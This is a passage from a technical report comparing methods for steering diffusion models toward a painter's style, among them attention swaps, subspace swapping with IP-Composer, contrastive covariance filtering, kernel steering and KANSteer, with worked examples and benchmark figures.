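| The same, with the keys shuffled between positions | 0.32 | 0.03 | −0.09 | 0.211 |
| The same, with the values' means and variances matched to the new picture's | −0.05 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.230 |
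| The reference's queries instead of its own | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.127 |

Shuffling the keys, which separates each value from its own key, preserved most of the colour but almost none of the texture. Matching the overall statistics of the values removed the colour and left about half of the texture. Colour therefore depends mainly on averages and spreads over the whole picture, which a uniform shift can alter. Texture depends on which key goes with which value, and a single average doesn't capture that pairing.

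Gatys, Ecker and Bethge introduced neural style transfer in 2015 and represented style with the Gram matrix, the basis of the VGG style loss described earlier. Each entry of the matrix, divided by the number of positions, equals the product of two feature maps' averages plus their covariance. Averaging activations over positions keeps the averages but discards the covariance, which raises the same concern.

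Averaging feature maps over positions loses information about which features occur together. Suppose a picture has four positions, and one map responds to brushstrokes and another to blue. For blue strokes on a pale ground, both maps have the values 1, 0, 1, 0. For pale strokes on a blue ground, the stroke map is the same but the blue map is 0, 1, 0, 1. Both pictures have the average (0.5, 0.5), so the difference between their means is zero, but their Gram entries for the pair of maps are 2 and 0. Adding the same vector to every position has a similar limit, because it changes the averages but none of the covariances in that layer.

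Averaged vectors still produce recognisable styles, as Konovalova's and Gaintseva's teams found. LouvreSAE even works with a CLIP embedding that has no positions. One likely reason is that a single feature in a deep layer can stand for a combination, such as blue strokes, which averaging preserves. Another is that the later layers are nonlinear, so they can turn the same shift into different marks on sky and foliage. The vector would then act much like a prompt, triggering a style that the generator can already produce. If so, the method may work less well for an obscure painter, and most of the evidence comes from styles with well-known names.

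Lee and colleagues' remedy is to handle the parts separately, with one reference picture each for colour, texture and structure:

- **Colour:** in the later steps, the method moves the new picture's patches within the three colour dimensions until their distribution matches the reference's.
- **Texture:** the new picture attends to the reference's keys and values, after the method has weakened the position signals in the keys that would otherwise copy objects and layout.
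- **Structure:** the method blends in the reference's queries during the early steps only.

The main benchmark had 250 combinations of three references and a prompt. The researchers scored each picture on how well it met all four requirements together, so failing one lowered the score sharply. StyleComposer scored 0.621, and the best of seven alternatives scored 0.432. In a separate study, 30 people made a total of 600 choices, each among eight pictures. They chose StyleComposer's picture 33.3 per cent of the time, against 20.0 per cent for the runner-up. Three of the alternatives matched the texture reference more closely, but they tended to copy objects from it too. StyleComposer's prompt named the medium of the texture reference, and without this it scored 0.562.

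This method requires no training, but it is less convenient than a vector because it must run the texture reference through the network again for each new picture. It also copies from individual pictures instead of finding what forty canvases share.

### How much one direction achieves

In the PixArt experiments, adding a second principal component to the first looked better than the first alone. Wu and Summa (2026), in *SteeringDiffusion*, give a figure for what a single direction misses. They left Stable Diffusion 1.5 unchanged and trained a small module on about 250 ArtBench pictures in one style. The module converts the prompt into a short code, and the code into a scale and a shift for every channel in nine blocks. The change to a block's activations is

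Δ = s f(t) (γ ⊙ h̃ + β)

Here h̃ is the normalised activation, γ holds the scales, β holds the shifts, and ⊙ is channel-by-channel multiplication. The steering strength is s, and f(t) keeps the change small in the early steps. If γ were zero and β the same for every prompt, this would be ordinary steering with one vector per block.

Wu and Summa then extracted a single fixed direction from the trained module's changes. At equal content preservation, this direction achieved about 69 per cent of the module's style shift. Steering more strongly along it made the style noticeable but severely disrupted the generation. When they ran the sampler backwards from the finished pictures, the recovered starting noise had a cosine similarity below 0.80 with the original.

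For any one prompt, the module adds only one shift to each block, so the 69 per cent figure doesn't show that a style needs several directions at once. The module's advantage must come from scaling and from adjusting to the prompt. Adjusting to the prompt addresses the first problem, that the right shift depends on the subject. Scaling partly addresses the second, because multiplying two channels also multiplies their covariance. The module can therefore strengthen an existing pattern, but it can't create one where the covariance is zero. It also uses the same scales and shifts at every position, which is further evidence that style doesn't require separate adjustments for each patch.

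Little adjustment seems necessary, since codes longer than 16 numbers brought no statistically significant gain. When both preserved content equally well, the module shifted style 33 to 80 per cent more than a LoRA of similar size trained on the same pictures, so changing activations is not inherently weaker than changing weights.

The style and content scores all come from CLIP, and no people rated the pictures. The style shift is the rise in similarity to the average embedding of the style pictures, so it also increases when images drift towards the subjects those pictures usually show. The fixed direction also came from a trained module, so a principal component of forty paintings could do much worse. Wu and Summa didn't test a mean difference.

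### Swapping a subspace

One alternative to adding a vector is to replace part of a picture's embedding with the same part of another's. Dorfman, Cohen-Bar and colleagues (2025), in *IP-Composer*, do this with SVD. To transfer a pattern, for instance, they proceed as follows:

1. Ask a language model for about 150 short descriptions of different patterns, and encode them with CLIP's text encoder.
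2. Apply SVD to the table of text embeddings and keep the first r directions, usually 30 or 120. These span a subspace for patterns.
3. Project both pictures' embeddings onto the subspace, and replace one projection with the other.

If e_ref is the embedding of the picture to change, e_c is the embedding of the picture with the wanted pattern, and P is the projection onto the subspace, the new embedding is

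e = e_ref − P e_ref + P e_c

IP-Adapter then passes the result to SDXL. The formula sets the pattern to a particular value instead of changing it by a fixed amount, so it can't overshoot when the first picture already has the pattern. This also helps with uncentred SVD, whose first direction tends to lie close to the average of the data. Adding that direction would distort a picture, but swapping it does little harm if both pictures have about the same amount of it.

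Dorfman and colleagues also tried building the subspace from images, which they generated from the same descriptions and encoded with CLIP before applying SVD. This version leaked more unwanted content because the generator had added backgrounds and other details that the descriptions didn't mention. These details varied from image to image, so they took up the leading SVD directions. The experiment is close to applying SVD to a style set, and the simple model explains why it failed.

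Text embeddings avoid the problem because a description of a pattern contains almost nothing else. To isolate a minor painter's style from forty canvases, a user could write descriptions of many painting styles, find the subspace of their embeddings, and project the mean difference onto it. The descriptions would only define what counts as style, so none would need to name the painter or describe the work accurately. The projection should remove the painter's preference for countryside scenes from the vector, but it would also remove any quality that the descriptions miss. Nobody seems to have tested this on a painter's work.

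When the descriptions listed types of outfit but no colours, IP-Composer transferred the outfit without its colour. CLIP also entangles some concepts, so putting a leopard's pattern on a zebra's body tended to produce animals with a giraffe's head.

### Keeping what the references share

Makino and colleagues use only the pictures, without any text, to choose which part to replace. Their method, Visual Concept Blending, works on the 3,072 numbers in IP-Adapter's four image tokens. It copies only the numbers that are nearly equal in two reference images, and a threshold sets how close they must be. This is nearly the reverse of PCA, which finds the directions along which the references differ most.

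The researchers showed 100 people a source picture, a generated picture and four pairs of references, and asked which pair had produced the result. In the artwork part, each pair came from a different period of Picasso's career. In three of the four cases, people identified the pair more often than they did for an unsteered picture. The exception was the pair from his Neoclassical and Surrealist periods, whose colours are close to natural. People can identify the right pair even when the result copies its style only partly. They recognised the Cubist pair, but the researchers point out that one result lacked Cubism's geometric shapes and multiple viewpoints. It had probably picked up the palette and some of the brushwork.

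Two pictures can easily match on a number by chance. If a number is unrelated to the style and follows a bell curve across pictures, its values in two references will be within half a standard deviation of each other about 28 per cent of the time. With forty paintings, keeping only the numbers with a small standard deviation across the whole set would make chance matches rare, but it would still keep numbers that reflect a recurring subject. When both references were castles, for example, raising the threshold turned a car into a castle.

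The method also depends on each number having a separate meaning. If the style is a direction that combines hundreds of numbers, no single number has to agree. LouvreSAE applies a similar rule to learned features, which are more likely to have separate meanings.

### Contrasting with other sets of pictures

A low spread within the style set is weak evidence by itself, because some numbers hardly vary from picture to picture in any style. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) compare the spread in one set with the spread in others. They tested their method only on language models, but the mathematics would be the same for paintings.

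The method starts with several sets of examples, one with the wanted concept and the others without it. It measures everything from the average of the sets' averages. Let S be a set's scatter matrix, which gives the average squared distance from that centre along each direction. The method computes

A = S_target − r × (average S of the other sets)

where r sets how heavily the other sets count. The researchers tuned r for each concept. The method keeps the directions along which A is largest and projects the target's mean shift onto them. So the average still supplies the steering vector, and the covariance only filters it.

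Suppose that, in this report's model of style and content, C sets have content that varies in the same way and only one has the style shift s. With r = 1, the filter cancels the content terms, and A becomes (1 − 2/C) s sᵀ, whose only direction is s. Style therefore doesn't need to contribute more variance than the main content variance λ, as it must when PCA is applied to pooled sets. The factor 1 − 2/C is 0.8 with ten sets. With one styled set and one neutral set, it is zero and the method finds nothing.

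The filter can also remove a painter's preferred subject. Suppose a painter's pictures average 2 on a style axis with no variation, and 3 on a garden axis with a variance of 1, both measured from the common centre. Their scatter is 4 for style and 3² + 1 = 10 for gardens. Other painters average about zero on both axes, but their pictures have a variance of 16 on the garden axis because some show gardens and others don't. Subtracting the other painters' scatter leaves 4 for style and −6 for gardens. The filter therefore keeps only the style axis, which changes the mean shift from (2, 3) to (2, 0).

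Xenos and colleagues tested the same situation with text. For ten concepts, they built sets in which about 90 per cent of the examples came from one topic. An unfiltered mean vector scored 0.565 with balanced topics and 0.306 with skewed topics, and its cosine with the unwanted topic's direction was 0.849. The filtered vector scored 0.543 despite the skew, and its cosine with that direction was 0.071. Using topic labels to remove the topic direction exactly gave a score of 0.583.

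The method beat every other kind of steering on all four benchmarks with each of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. On AxBench, it scored 75 to 151 per cent higher than the ordinary mean difference.

With only forty canvases, the filter would be less reliable. In thousands of dimensions, a small set always varies along some directions by chance, and other sets are unlikely to vary along the same ones. Those directions would look specific to the painter and pass the filter. It would be sensible to try the method first on CLIP embeddings, which have fewer dimensions. The other sets could be works by other painters with similarly varied subjects.

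### Steering that depends on the activation

The remaining remedies let the direction change with the activation. Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Kernelized Activation Steering*, keep all the recorded activations instead of only their averages. Each activation b in the target set attracts the current activation x, and each activation a in the source set repels it:

average of k(x, b)(b − x) − average of k(x, a)(a − x)

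The weight k(x, y) = exp(−|x − y|² / 2σ²) is close to 1 for nearby activations and falls towards zero with distance. The method usually takes a single step of fixed length in the resulting direction. Replacing this kernel with a simpler one, the dot product, makes the direction exactly the mean difference.

Suppose a painter's early canvases sit at −3 on a brightness axis and the late ones at +3, while photographs average 0. The mean difference is zero, so it pushes new pictures towards neither period. If nearer canvases count for more, using a Gaussian weight with σ = 2, a photograph at +1 is pulled about 1.2 towards the late canvases and 0.5 towards the early ones, so it moves towards the late style. But the nearest canvases may be near because of their subject. A garden photograph would be pulled most strongly towards the garden canvases and might pick up some of their content.

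In thousands of dimensions, distances between points tend to be similar. If all the weights were equal, the terms in x would cancel and the formula would reduce to a multiple of the mean difference. The kernel can therefore improve on the mean difference only to the extent that some references are closer than others.

Abdullaev and colleagues tested their kernel method on images by adding cyberpunk style tags to 512 photo captions and using activations from the fast version of Flux.1 with and without the tags. They compared it with Mean-AcT, an earlier method based on averages, on 60 new captions. An automatic style classifier gave the kernel method higher scores at most steering strengths. Near the highest strength, its pictures still matched the original captions well. This evidence is encouraging but limited, since it covers one style with a familiar name and both sets of activations came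 from prompts.

Butt and colleagues, who had found that intermediate states of a concept lie off the straight line between its ends, replaced the line with a curve. Their method, KANSteer, learns a function e that assigns each activation a position along the concept, and a function g that gives the point on the curve for each position. The steering vector is

g(e(x) + α) − g(e(x))

A step of the same size α can thus move straight hair towards wavy along one direction and wavy hair towards curly along another. The curve was fitted to five ordered prompts for each of ten concepts, such as age, season and hair curliness, and compared with a straight line fitted to the same data. In the one-step setting of Flux.1's fast version, the curve improved FID from 47.9 to 28.6 and raised a score for moving the picture in the intended direction from 0.108 to 0.170. It still left 47 per cent of the variation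 in the activation changes unexplained, compared with 62 per cent for the line.

Before fitting, the researchers discarded the 1 per cent of patches with the longest activation vectors. In the block they studied, the longest vector was 120 to 160 times the median length, and deleting the block's update to these patches didn't visibly change the picture. They estimate that without this filter, such patches would account for about 99 per cent of the total squared length. PCA on unfiltered patches from this block could easily return a direction for these few patches, so the same filter is worth applying before PCA.

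None of the ten concepts was an art style, and a folder of paintings has no ordered steps from "no style" to "full style". If the paintings are dated and the painter's work changed steadily, a curve fitted to them in order of year could move a picture from the early style to the late one through the stages in between.
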